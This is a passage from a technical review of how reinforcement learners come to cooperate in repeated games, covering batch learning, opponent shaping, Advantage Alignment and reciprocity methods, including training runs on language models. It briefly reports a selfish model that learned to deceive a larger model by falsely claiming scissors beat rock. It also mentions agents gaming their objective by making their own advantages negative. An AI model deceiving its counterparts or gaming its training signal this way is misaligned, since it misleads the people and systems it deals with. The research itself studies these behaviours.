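SQLoss changes the learner's objective, although it leaves the game's payoffs and the recorded rewards unchanged and repeats only rewards that the learner received. The example of the coin-flipping co-player shows that the learner no longer maximises its expected reward. The extra term works like a bonus for repeating an action after a good round and a penalty for repeating it after a bad one. Weighting joint actions can similarly be equivalent to changing the rewards.

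*Learned Collusion* (2023) introduces a bias more openly. Its agents learn ordinary action values and then choose the action with the highest

Q(a) + b G(a)

where G is a fixed preference among actions and b, which here has nothing to do with a baseline, sets its strength. At b = 0, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. The learned values remain the agent's own estimates, and anyone can see how much the bias adds to them. In SQLoss, the bias depends on the critic's estimate and changes during training. It fades after CC once the learner expects to go on cooperating, because the last reward then equals the expected average.

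### Testing the response instead of imagining it

SQLoss leaves the co-player's response out of the imagined rounds. *Learning through Probing*, the 2018 method that sorts stored play by joint action, instead has its probes play five real rounds for each group and learn as they go. The algorithm then resets the probes and trains the players on the summed rewards, with η again setting how much the later rounds count. If only one of the two agents is a learner, its probe plays against the real opponent.

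The paper's text describes the groups in terms of the reward the agent received. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is equivalent to grouping by joint action, since each joint action gives the agent a different reward. In other games, grouping by reward would let an agent use the method without seeing what the co-player did.

The researchers also compared the method with a version of Hyper-Q, which predicts the co-player's next action. Against fixed strategies, Hyper-Q did at least as well as the other methods. It scored 305 over 100 rounds against the strategy that tests for retaliation, about twice as much as either of the others. But when two Hyper-Q learners played each other, they learned to defect faster than any other pair. Each correctly predicted that the other was becoming more likely to defect, and defecting was the best reply. Predicting a co-player's next action is little help if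 the learner ignores how its own behaviour will change the co-player.

Learning through Probing does take this into account, but it puts the result into the reward. Suppose that CC continues, while any other joint action leads to four rounds of DD. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player then trains on these totals in place of the payoff for a single round:

| η | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
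| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 14.7 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 |

At η = 0.5 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At the two higher values it has become a stag hunt.

This helps to explain why cooperation appeared only when η reached about 0.7, even though steady cooperation starts to beat a defection followed by retaliation at 0.52. At 0.52, cooperating is worthwhile only if the co-player is almost certain to cooperate too. If the co-player cooperates half the time, as an untrained one might, η has to exceed about 0.64, which is close to the observed threshold.

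The paper describes the method both as using "an adjusted reward function" and as leaving the objective function unchanged. Learning through Probing belongs with the methods that change the reward because the player trains on the adjusted totals, even though the method starts by sorting the records.

SQLoss needs no extra rounds and no access to the other agent, but two SQLoss learners cooperate only because each actually retaliates when exploited. Learning through Probing can measure retaliation before the player commits to a policy, but it needs five extra rounds and updates for every group. Fewer than five rounds gave less consistent results, and more than five made little difference. If the probe starts retaliating after one update, it also reveals little about a co-player that needs a thousand updates to do so.

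## How many rounds to collect before each update

A learner that updates after every round reacts to each lucky or unlucky outcome. In batch learning, both agents keep their policies fixed for K rounds, and then each updates on everything it recorded. K can determine whether two learners end up cooperating, even though it changes neither the game nor the recorded rewards.

### Playing first, then averaging

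Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, give the procedure for learners that estimate action values:

1. Play K rounds with a fixed policy, recording each state, own action, reward and next state.
2. Sort the records into groups by state and own action.
3. For each record, work out the error, meaning the gap between what the round suggests the action is worth and the current estimate. Average the errors within each group.
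4. Move each estimate by α times its group's average error, and leave it alone if the group is empty.

For a group of n records, the average error is

(1/n) Σ [(1 − γ) r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the values, so that permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3 instead of 30.

The learner from the first example, now without the rescaling, values defection after CC at 18. In one batch, it defects after CC ten times, and the co-player cooperates in six of those rounds and defects in four. If the learner values state DC at 16 and state DD at 10, each of the six rounds gives a target of 19.4 and each of the four gives 10, for an average of 15.64. With α = 0.1, one update on that average moves the estimate from 18 to 17.76. At K = 1, the learner would make ten updates and end up between 15.7 and 17.2, depending on the order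 of the outcomes.

As K grows, each group's average approaches the exact expectation against the co-player's current policy. If the state is the last joint action, the target for action a becomes

Σ y(b | s) [(1 − γ) r(a, b) + γ V(a, b)]

where y(b | s) is the probability that the co-player chooses b after joint action s, and the next state is simply (a, b). With unlimited rounds the learner could also find out what each next state is really worth, so Barfuss and colleagues replace the estimates V with the true values under the current policies. No randomness remains, and the starting point alone determines the path. The path need not settle down, however. In a two-state version of matching pennies, learners that combined a policy with a critic moved chaotically.

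When the state is the last joint action, there are eight groups, two for each of CC, CD, DC and DD. Each group contains rounds with the same previous joint action and the same current action by the learner, whatever the co-player currently does. The co-player's current moves therefore enter each average as often as the co-player made them, so the grouping, unlike extra weight on CC and DD, creates no false link between simultaneous choices. The grouping also lets the agent learn a separate reply to each joint action, which it needs to detect reciprocity and to reciprocate.

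The averages are accurate only if the co-player also keeps its policy fixed during the batch. This holds in these models because both agents update at the same time. If the co-player updated midway, the learner would average over two different policies, much as it does when it reuses old data from a replay buffer.

### Where learning leads without noise

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022) studied pairs of learners that remembered one round. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0. The temptation and sucker's payoffs were 1.5 and −0.2 in one game, and 1.25 and −0.25 in another. The agents chose at random with probability ε and otherwise took the action with the higher estimated value.

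Only three strategies can be stable when both players use them. The first is always defecting. The second is grim trigger, which in this one-round version cooperates only after both players cooperated. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which also cooperates after both defected.

Grim trigger sustains little cooperation between agents that explore. At ε = 0.1, each agent makes the unintended move in 5% of rounds. A pair playing grim trigger leaves mutual cooperation (CC) as soon as either agent defects by accident. It returns only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, so it spends 2.5% of rounds in CC. A pair playing win-stay, lose-shift recovers in two rounds and spends about 82% of rounds in CC.

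If exploration is rare, win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), because a player who defects gains T − R now but loses R − P in the next round. This threshold is 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1, which no discount factor exceeds, so the cooperative results below do not apply to that version of the dilemma.

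Even if win-stay, lose-shift is stable, learners may not reach it. With perfect information and α = 1, each learner switches straight to its best reply to the other's last strategy, and at most 4 of the 256 possible strategy pairs lead to win-stay, lose-shift. Learners reached it much more often with smaller steps. With α and ε below 0.1, between 40% and 50% of 250 random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, still without sampling noise. When either parameter was larger, more than half of the starting points led to permanent defection.

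### What sampling noise adds

Barfuss and Meylahn then gave 1,000 pairs finite batches, with K = 4,096 in the first game and 2,048 in the second, and set α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%, about twice the best result without noise. At α = 0.3, fewer than half of the noise-free learners would have reached that strategy, so noise accounts for at least 30 percentage points. These are percentages of pairs, not rounds, and the successful pairs still defect sometimes while they explore.

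It may seem odd that averages over 4,096 rounds are noisy at all. But when both agents prefer to defect in every state, the records fall very unevenly into the eight groups. At ε = 0.1, the expected numbers are:

| Last joint action | Learner then cooperates | Learner then defects |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.5 | 10 |
| CD | 10 | 185 |
| DC | 10 | 185 |
| DD | 185 | 3,512 |

The learner's estimate of cooperation after CC is based on about one record in every two batches. In the first game, the expected reward for cooperating after CC is −0.14, compared with 0.075 for defecting. Suppose both agents happen to cooperate after CC, each receives a reward of 1, and neither has another record of cooperating after CC in that batch. With α = 0.3, each agent's estimate of cooperation rises by 0.3 × 1.14 = 0.34, which is more than the gap of 0.215. Both agents learn from the same round, so both now prefer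 to cooperate after CC. An infinite batch would also have included such rounds, but in their correct proportion, so the estimates would not have changed.

After that, the pair no longer depends on luck. Both agents are now playing grim trigger, and being in CC is worth about 8.3 more than being in DD. Cooperating after DD costs 0.215 but has a 5% chance of leading to CC, which is worth 0.41 after discounting. The expected updates therefore push the agents toward cooperating after DD as well. (Both agents cooperate twice in a row by accident only about once in 160,000 rounds, so an escape along this route takes a while.)

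As a more general explanation, Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that win-stay, lose-shift withstands noise better than grim trigger and permanent defection. Their runs fit this hypothesis, since the shares of pairs playing those two strategies first rose and then fell, while the share playing win-stay, lose-shift kept rising.

The experiments also varied the batch size K from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, along with α and ε, and measured how many pairs played win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds. For many combinations, nearly all pairs did. At ε = 0.3 few did, and at ε = 0.03 learning was slow. Batch size had no consistent effect over the whole range, but when α and ε were 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds gave high cooperation quickly.

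These large batches helped compared with updating after every round (K = 1). In one test, learners with K = 1 also ended up cooperating almost always, but they needed on the order of a million rounds, while the batch learners needed on the order of 100,000. The K = 1 test also used a smaller step size and less exploration, so batch size may not explain the whole difference.

### When larger batches trap learners in defection

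*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* measures the effect of batch size in a simpler game, a stag hunt without memory. Each player earns a reward of 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. All runs started in mutual defection, and smaller batches led to cooperation sooner.

The size of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. The chance of a switch between the two stable outcomes shrinks much faster. If exploration is rare but each batch still contains both actions, the switching rates are roughly

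from defection to cooperation: exp[−B (P − S)² / (α (R − S)²)]

from cooperation to defection: exp[−B (R − T)² / (α (T − P)²)]

With these payoffs and α = 0.1, the exponents are −0.625B for an escape from defection and −40B for an escape from cooperation. Doubling the batch from 16 to 32 makes an escape from defection about 22,000 times rarer. An escape from cooperation is rarer still at any batch size, so over a long enough run the learners spend most of their time cooperating. A larger batch therefore makes existing cooperation last longer, but learners that are defecting also take longer to start cooperating. Since only the ratio B/α matters, halving the step size has the same effect as doubling the batch.

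Noise favours cooperation only in some games. The paper shows that it does so in a stag hunt if R + S exceeds T + P, meaning that cooperating is the better reply to a co-player who flips a coin. The derivation also assumes self-play, in which the learner faces a copy of its own current policy, so when noise makes the learner switch to cooperation, its co-player switches too. A co-player with a separate policy would probably keep defecting, and the learner would soon go back to defecting as well.

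The researchers also used batches of 64 in games with more structure, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 5, agents that began by always defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift.

In another game, the agents saw only whether their environment was productive or degraded, not past actions. Cooperation gave the co-player 5 in the productive state and 2 in the degraded one. Mutual cooperation kept or restored the productive state, and any defection led to the degraded one. The agents learned to cooperate in both states. A defection saves 1 now and lowers the next round's benefit by 3, so cooperation is stable when γ exceeds 1/3. The learners sorted their records by the environment's state and their own action, without using joint actions.

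Batches of a single round can also produce cooperation by mistake. Suppose two identical learners without memory play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives 2 to the other player, and both start with high estimates for both actions. If they come to prefer defection, both defect, and frequent updates soon lower its estimate. Cooperation keeps its old, high estimate because they rarely try it, so they go back to cooperating. At an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, they prefer cooperation more than 99% of the time, although defecting would always earn a higher reward. The effect disappears once ε exceeds 0.29. It would also disappear with batches large enough to contain both actions every time, because the two estimates would stay equally up to date.

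### Starting values and self-play

Learners can also leave mutual defection without any noise if their starting estimates are right. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves this for K = 1 and memory of one round. Both players choose their actions from the same table of action values. At first the table favours defection in every state, and the last joint action was DD. With the payoffs of Barfuss and Meylahn's first game, γ = 0.6 and no exploration, learning goes like this:

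1. Both players defect, and the estimate for defecting after DD sinks toward 0. When it falls below the estimate for cooperating after DD, they start cooperating there.
2. They still defect after CC, so play alternates between CC and DD. The estimate for defecting after CC sinks toward 0.94, its true value under this pattern. When it falls below the estimate for cooperating after CC, they start cooperating there too.
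3. They remain at CC, and the estimate for cooperating climbs to 2.5.

For this to work, the estimate for cooperating after DD must start between 0 and 0.94. The estimate for cooperating after CC must start between 0.94 and 2.5, and above the estimate for defecting after DD. The cooperative estimates must therefore be optimistic, but not too optimistic, compared with what the players are getting. The paper's example uses a cooperation incentive of 1.8, on a scale from 1 to 2, with γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. Breaking any one of the three conditions in the proof kept the learners from reaching win-stay, lose-shift.

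Much of this result comes from the players sharing a table. Without exploration, two players with the same table always make the same move, so CD and DC never occur, and the learner is in effect choosing between CC and DD. The assumption that the co-player matches one's own action misled the weighted learner earlier, but it is true here. Because CD and DC never occur, the players also never learn how to respond to a one-sided defection. They would retaliate only because their starting values favoured defection in those states.

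A second theorem allows exploration, which occasionally makes the two players' moves differ. If ε and α are small enough, the learners reach a cooperative strategy with probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. "Cooperative" here includes the alternating pattern of step 2, even though those players defect every second round.

The researchers tested many combinations of α and ε, running each 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely. At ε = 0.2, where win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable, no run achieved cooperation. After 500 iterations of training against a random player, a small neural network also learned win-stay, lose-shift by playing itself.

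Small steps reduce the effect of randomness on learning. This helps in the self-play proof, where the starting values already lead to cooperation and randomness can only interfere. It slows the escape from defection in the stag hunt, because the expected updates there lead back to defection and only randomness can overcome them.

Starting values seem to matter less for learners that do not share a table. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of separate Q-learners that updated after every round, with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1. The learners came to cooperate in much the same set of games whether their starting values were optimistic or pessimistic.

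To predict the boundary, Schaefer used a model of a population that chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection. The model measures how strongly the population is pulled toward each strategy, and cooperation appeared once the ratio of the two pulls passed a critical value. This ratio depends on all four payoffs, including the sucker's payoff, which does not affect whether win-stay, lose-shift is stable when exploration is rare. Raising the sucker's payoff can therefore make cooperation easier to reach even where it does not make cooperation more stable. Schaefer found the boundary in simulations and did not prove it.

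### Learners of different speeds

Variation between agents can replace noise within each agent. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents playing a game in which cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raised its co-player's by 1. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its co-player cooperated and another, called its forgiveness, of cooperating after its co-player defected. In each step, every agent calculated exactly how a small change in its strategy would affect its average payoff against the whole population, then changed its strategy in the direction that most increased that payoff. This is equivalent to learning from an infinite batch.

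When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting and earned a payoff near 0. When their rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended up near generous tit-for-tat. This strategy always cooperates after cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. Each agent then earned nearly the full-cooperation payoff of 0.5 a round.

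Both populations at first became almost completely unforgiving. As before, cooperating more increased an agent's reward only with co-players whose reciprocity exceeded c/b, here 0.5. By then, fast learners had lost most of their reciprocity, but some slow learners had not, and a few of these can outweigh many defectors. For an agent with a reciprocity of 0.9, one co-player with the same reciprocity pushes it toward cooperation about 42 times as strongly as one permanent defector pushes it toward defection. For an agent with a reciprocity of 0.1, the ratio is only about two. The more reciprocal agents therefore moved toward tit-for-tat first, which gave the others an incentive to do the same.

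Varied learning rates mattered early on, while they could preserve reciprocity. The researchers checked this by changing the rates once forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after everyone switched to the same low rate, while one that had learned at a single rate still ended in defection after its rates became varied.

Varied rates also helped populations recover. In 500 simulations for each type, the researchers disturbed populations that had already reached generous tit-for-tat. Those with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, and those with uniform rates never did. Larger benefits made cooperation more common, and greater variation in rates allowed it at somewhat smaller benefits. In populations of 10, the outcome often depended on chance, but in populations of 1,000 it was nearly certain one way or the other.

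A learning rate is equivalent to giving all of an agent's records the same weight rather than sorting them, so a designer could produce the same variety by weighting whole agents differently. However, the method needs a population in which every agent follows the same kind of gradient.

Adding a little random noise to the updates also led a population with uniform rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair with the same kind of noise still ended in mutual defection. Barfuss and Meylahn's noisy pairs did learn to cooperate, probably because they could play win-stay, lose-shift. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents could not, because that strategy depends on the agent's own last move as well as the co-player's, and they conditioned only on the co-player's.

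## Weighting updates by how the shared history went

Noise, starting values and a mix of learning speeds can all lead learners to cooperate, but none of them lets a learner take into account that its co-player is learning too. Opponent shaping does. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, whose next update will move its parameters θ₂ a small step in the direction that raises its own return V₂. The agent then chooses its own parameters θ₁ to maximise

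V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. This is the agent's return after the co-player's next step. If the agent cooperates only with cooperators, the co-player's next step will be toward cooperation, and the agent's update takes that benefit into account. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, repeated the original experiment with exact gradients. LOLA learners averaged −1.04 a round in a prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation pays −1 and full defection −2, while naive learners averaged −1.98.

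Differentiating through the co-player's step requires second derivatives that link each of the agent's parameters to each of the co-player's. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules the method out for language models. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, the full table of second derivatives would have 49 billion billion entries. The agent also has to know the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, or fit a model of whatever it cannot observe.

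### Deriving the Advantage Alignment rule

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, do without the imagined learning step. They assume that every player learns to maximise its own return, and that the co-player chooses action b in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ₂(s, b)). Here Q₂ is the co-player's action value, and β sets how strongly it favours the better action. The derivation then goes like this:

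1. The co-player's action values depend on how the learner will respond later. By changing its policy, the learner therefore changes what the co-player does.
2. This adds a term to the gradient of the learner's return. For each round, the term is the learner's advantage A₁ times the gradient of log π₂(b | s) with respect to the learner's own parameters. If the round went well for the learner, it should make the co-player's action more likely.
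3. Under the softmax assumption, log π₂ is βQ₂ minus a normalising term, which the derivation drops. The learner should therefore make the actions that were good for it more valuable to the co-player.
4. It can do this only through its own later actions. Each of them changes the co-player's return in proportion to the co-player's advantage A₂ in that later round.
5. Collecting all the terms that multiply the learner's action in round t gives a modified advantage:

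A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ S(t) A₂(t)

S(t) = γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …

The learner then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update with A* in place of A₁. S is the discounted sum of its own past advantages, so it is positive if the shared history has gone better for the learner than it expected. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the extra term works out as follows:

| Past sum S | Co-player's advantage in this round | Extra term | Learner's action becomes |
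|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +1.8 | more likely |
| +2 | −1 | −1.8 | less likely |
| −2 | +1 | −1.8 | less likely |
| −2 | −1 | +1.8 | more likely |

After a good history, the learner moves toward actions that help the co-player. After a bad one, it moves toward actions that hurt it.

The published discounting is partly a choice, since carrying the discount factors through the steps above gives a plain sum of past advantages. The researchers' code uses a plain sum divided by the number of rounds so far, which they found worked better.

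Advantage Alignment weights each update by the history that came before it, rather than sorting records by joint action. It applies this weight to the co-player's advantage instead of the learner's own, so the method involves more than weighting.

Duque and colleagues also argue that older shaping methods multiply advantages in the same way. This is nearly exact for LOQA, whose extra term differs only by a factor of one minus the probability of the co-player's action. The argument is weaker for LOLA because the proof covers only the part of LOLA's gradient that holds the co-player's step fixed. It leaves out the shaping, which is the part that tracks how the learner changes that step.

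### Why this produces reciprocity

Suppose that both players still choose at random in the usual game, so each averages 2.25. A round of CC then has an advantage of 0.75 for the learner, CD −2.25, DC 2.75 and DD −1.25. Earlier rounds average out to zero, so on average S is 0.9 times the advantage of the last round. Cooperating now has an advantage of −0.75 for the learner. It brings the co-player 4 on average, for an advantage of 1.75. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the modified advantages of cooperating are these:

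| Last round | Average past sum S | Modified advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.68 | +0.31 |
| CD | −2.03 | −3.94 |
| DC | +2.48 | +3.15 |
| DD | −1.13 | −2.52 |

With Advantage Alignment, the learner becomes more cooperative after the co-player cooperates and less cooperative after it defects, which is tit-for-tat. This is because a round of the prisoner's dilemma goes well for the learner exactly when the co-player cooperates. The status-quo loss moved learners toward win-stay, lose-shift instead. The two methods differ most after DC, when the learner has defected and the co-player has cooperated. A learner with the status-quo loss then keeps defecting, while one with Advantage Alignment goes back to cooperating.

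Ordinary learners cooperate only if their co-players already reciprocate. This update trains players to reciprocate before doing so increases their reward, and once both reciprocate enough, their ordinary advantages also favour cooperation.

In this example, cooperation after CC grows from the start only if the constant β exceeds about 0.71. With a smaller constant, it declines at first, but more slowly than cooperation after DD, so some reciprocity can still develop. The right value depends on the units of the payoffs, because the extra term multiplies two advantages. Doubling every payoff doubles the learner's own advantage but quadruples the extra term. In the 2024 experiments, the constant ranged from 0.25 in the Coin Game to 3 in a negotiation game.

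Advantage Alignment cannot lead a pair of agents to cooperate if both always defect. Each agent then gets exactly what it expects, so all advantages are zero and so is the extra term.

### Results with small networks

Duque and colleagues first trained agents on 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, using agents that remembered the whole game. Averaged over ten training runs, the agents' responses to each joint action closely resembled tit-for-tat.

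Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this. No code was available for the experiment, and the paper does not list its payoffs, so they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs. None of their six runs learned the published policy. LOQA itself succeeded in only one of three runs with its published settings and in none of three with the settings in its code. Lee and colleagues left both methods out of their comparisons. The rebuilt method may have failed because of a detail the paper omits, but the result suggests that success depends on such details.

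Finished agents played the Coin Game against a range of others without further training. Each pairing covered ten training runs of each method and 50 games of 16 steps. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated, and agents that always defected could not exploit them. Overall they did about as well as LOQA's agents, so Advantage Alignment improved on LOQA by being simpler and needing less computation.

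Commons Harvest is a harder test. Seven agents see only their surroundings, as raw pixels, and eat apples from six bushes. The chance that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain nearby, and if none do, it never grows back. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but together they can strip the bushes permanently. In the evaluation, five copies of the tested agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. The score was the average return of the five copies, scaled so that random play scores 0 and an agent trained for a billion steps to exploit others scores 1.

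Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and the best baselines scored 0.94. One of these was PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards scored 0.39.

The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, with β = 1. The agents in that run succeeded partly by guarding their own bushes and zapping any agent that came near, which let them eat at a moderate pace. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At β = 2, most produced agents that moved between bushes and left some apples on each. These agents had the highest return as a group but did poorly in the evaluation because greedy agents could exploit them.

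### Language models

After ordinary training had made language models greedy, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment. They made two changes to suit large models. They ran groups of games from the same random seed and compared each game's return with the average of the others, instead of training a second network to predict returns. They also had the model play half of its games against earlier versions of itself.

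Their two games of dividing goods lasted ten rounds each. In Split No-Comm, both players can see how much each item is worth to each of them. In Trust-and-Split, each player holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Neither player can see the other's hand, so to work out their values they exchange one message each before making their claims. Claiming everything is the greedy strategy in both games. When the researchers removed one component at a time, with three training runs for each version, the average rewards were:

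| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as co-players | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without same-seed comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, the models always ended up greedy, even though they still faced a variety of earlier versions. So changing which co-players appear in the data was not enough to produce cooperation, though it was necessary in Split No-Comm.

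The trained models were fairly hard to exploit. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 against a player who always claimed everything, while that player earned 86.5. Against the same player, a permanent cooperator earned 68.3 to the player's 141.7. The trained models also took advantage of permanent cooperators to some extent, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

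In a further test, the researchers froze one agent and trained a new, purely selfish model against it in Trust-and-Split. Against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the selfish model learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish model learned to cooperate because cheating no longer increased its reward.

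Training was unreliable, however. Out of eight runs, two ended up greedy in each of the dividing games, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's output became malformed.

### Companies and investors

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied the rule to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year a company can spend part of its capital on slowing climate change. The company bears the cost, but everyone benefits from the lower risk of heatwaves, heavy rain and drought. The chance of each kind of event in year t is

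P₀ + μt / (1 + λU)

where P₀ is the starting risk, μ sets how fast the risk grows, U is everyone's total spending so far and λ is how effective that spending is.

There is a dilemma only at intermediate values of λ, where the interests of the company and the group conflict. If λ is very low, the spending is a waste even for the group, and if it is very high, a selfish company will spend anyway. Duque and colleagues found almost no conflict at the simulation's original value, which its designers had set to match climate estimates. Investors who cared about little except sustainability got much the same outcome as selfish ones. The researchers therefore multiplied λ by 70.

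In this modified economy, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including PPO with strong incentives for sustainable investment. It also kept working with up to ten agents, while PPO agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors. The comparison is not quite even, because all companies shared one policy under Advantage Alignment, as did all investors. PPO agents did worse with shared policies, so the researchers let them learn separately.

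It is less clear that the agents overcame a dilemma. In a dilemma of this kind, selfish companies should spend too little on the climate, but the selfish PPO agents spent too much. The Advantage Alignment agents reached the same final risk, the lowest possible, for less money by spending at the right moments and sharing the cost. Coordinating in this way is valuable, but it is different from resisting a temptation to free-ride.

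### What the rule assumes about the co-player

If the assumptions hold, the extra term is part of the gradient of the learner's own return, not a new objective. Ordinary learners omit it because they treat the co-player as fixed.

The assumptions are demanding, because the co-player must respond to a change in its action values at once and in a known way. This was only approximately true even in the experiments, where the co-players were policy-gradient learners whose choices followed their action values only after many updates. If the co-player does not respond at all, the extra term only adds bias. The modified advantages in the table above assume only that the co-player chooses at random, so a learner facing a co-player that always flips a coin starts moving toward tit-for-tat in exactly the same way. Tit-for-tat earns 2.25 a round against this co-player, less than the 3 earned by permanent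 defection.

During training, the learner must also know the co-player's advantages, which normally requires seeing its rewards. After training, the agent no longer needs this information. The method suits a designer who trains all the agents together, but not one whose agent learns while playing against someone else's. In their negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both players' values public so that their method would not have an unfair edge over PPO.

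Part of the extra term can also act like a changed reward. The investment paper splits the past sum S into its average, b, and the deviations from that average. The average part adds βγb times the co-player's advantage to every update, regardless of what happened before. If βγb equals 1, the learner in effect trains on the sum of both rewards. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this happens when b is about 1.11.

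When predictions are accurate, b is zero and only reciprocity remains. Duque and colleagues argue that predictions lag behind while a policy is improving, so results keep turning out better than expected and b is positive. The learner would therefore be unconditionally generous early in training, which could keep it from falling into defection. But if both players' returns are falling, as they do when naive learners come to defect, results keep turning out worse than expected, so b is negative and the learner moves toward hurting its co-player.

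Training the language models did not require this early generosity. Piche and colleagues compared each game with the others in its group, so the advantages in a group sum to zero and b is zero from the start. They found another way the extra term can outweigh an agent's own reward during learning. If β is too large, agents can increase the product of advantages by making their own advantages negative.

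Duque and colleagues offer a proof that their rule leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, which would limit how far it could distort the objective. The proof works when the players do not randomise, but not in general. Chicken is a counterexample. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. In one equilibrium, both players swerve half the time and average 2. The co-player then gets 3.5 on average when the learner swerves and 0.5 when it goes straight. After a round in which the co-player swerved, the learner's past sum is positive, so the extra term raises the learner's probability of swerving and moves it away from the equilibrium. The proof shows that a player's own actions have zero advantage when averaged over the other's moves, but the rule also depends on how the learner's action affects the co-player.

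### Estimating the co-player's value from one's own

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (2026) uses the learner's own value function with the roles swapped, so it does not need the co-player's rewards. Its reciprocity comes only from switching between cooperative and hostile policies. Unlike Advantage Alignment, it does not weight the co-player's interests by how past interactions went.

Morri and colleagues have the agent keep a running total of how far the co-player's actions fall short of what it expects. Each round, it compares the value of what the co-player did with the value it would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, and adds the shortfall to the total. In their prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperating agent expects 3 and gets 0 if the co-player defects, so each defection adds 3, counting single-round payoffs. When the total passes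 a threshold, the agent plays its hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds, then resets the total and cooperates again. Occasional defections add up because the total falls little, if at all, when the co-player cooperates as expected.

The switching turned out to be essential. Against a PPO learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round while the PPO learner earned 3.7. With switching, the pair reached nearly full cooperation. The researchers tried this with policies that they had trained in advance and then frozen, and with policies that the agent learned while playing. These were the two players' combined rewards:

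| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with frozen switching agent | PPO with learning switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore wants to name a slightly lower number than the other.

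This is stronger evidence than cooperation between copies, because the PPO learner did not use the method and was trained only on its own reward. However, it covers only one standard learner in two-player games. The swapped value function also makes sense only if the players have the same actions and similar interests, though it can still work when their payoffs differ somewhat. Copies of the agent still reached the best total in a prisoner's dilemma where one player's payoffs were 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

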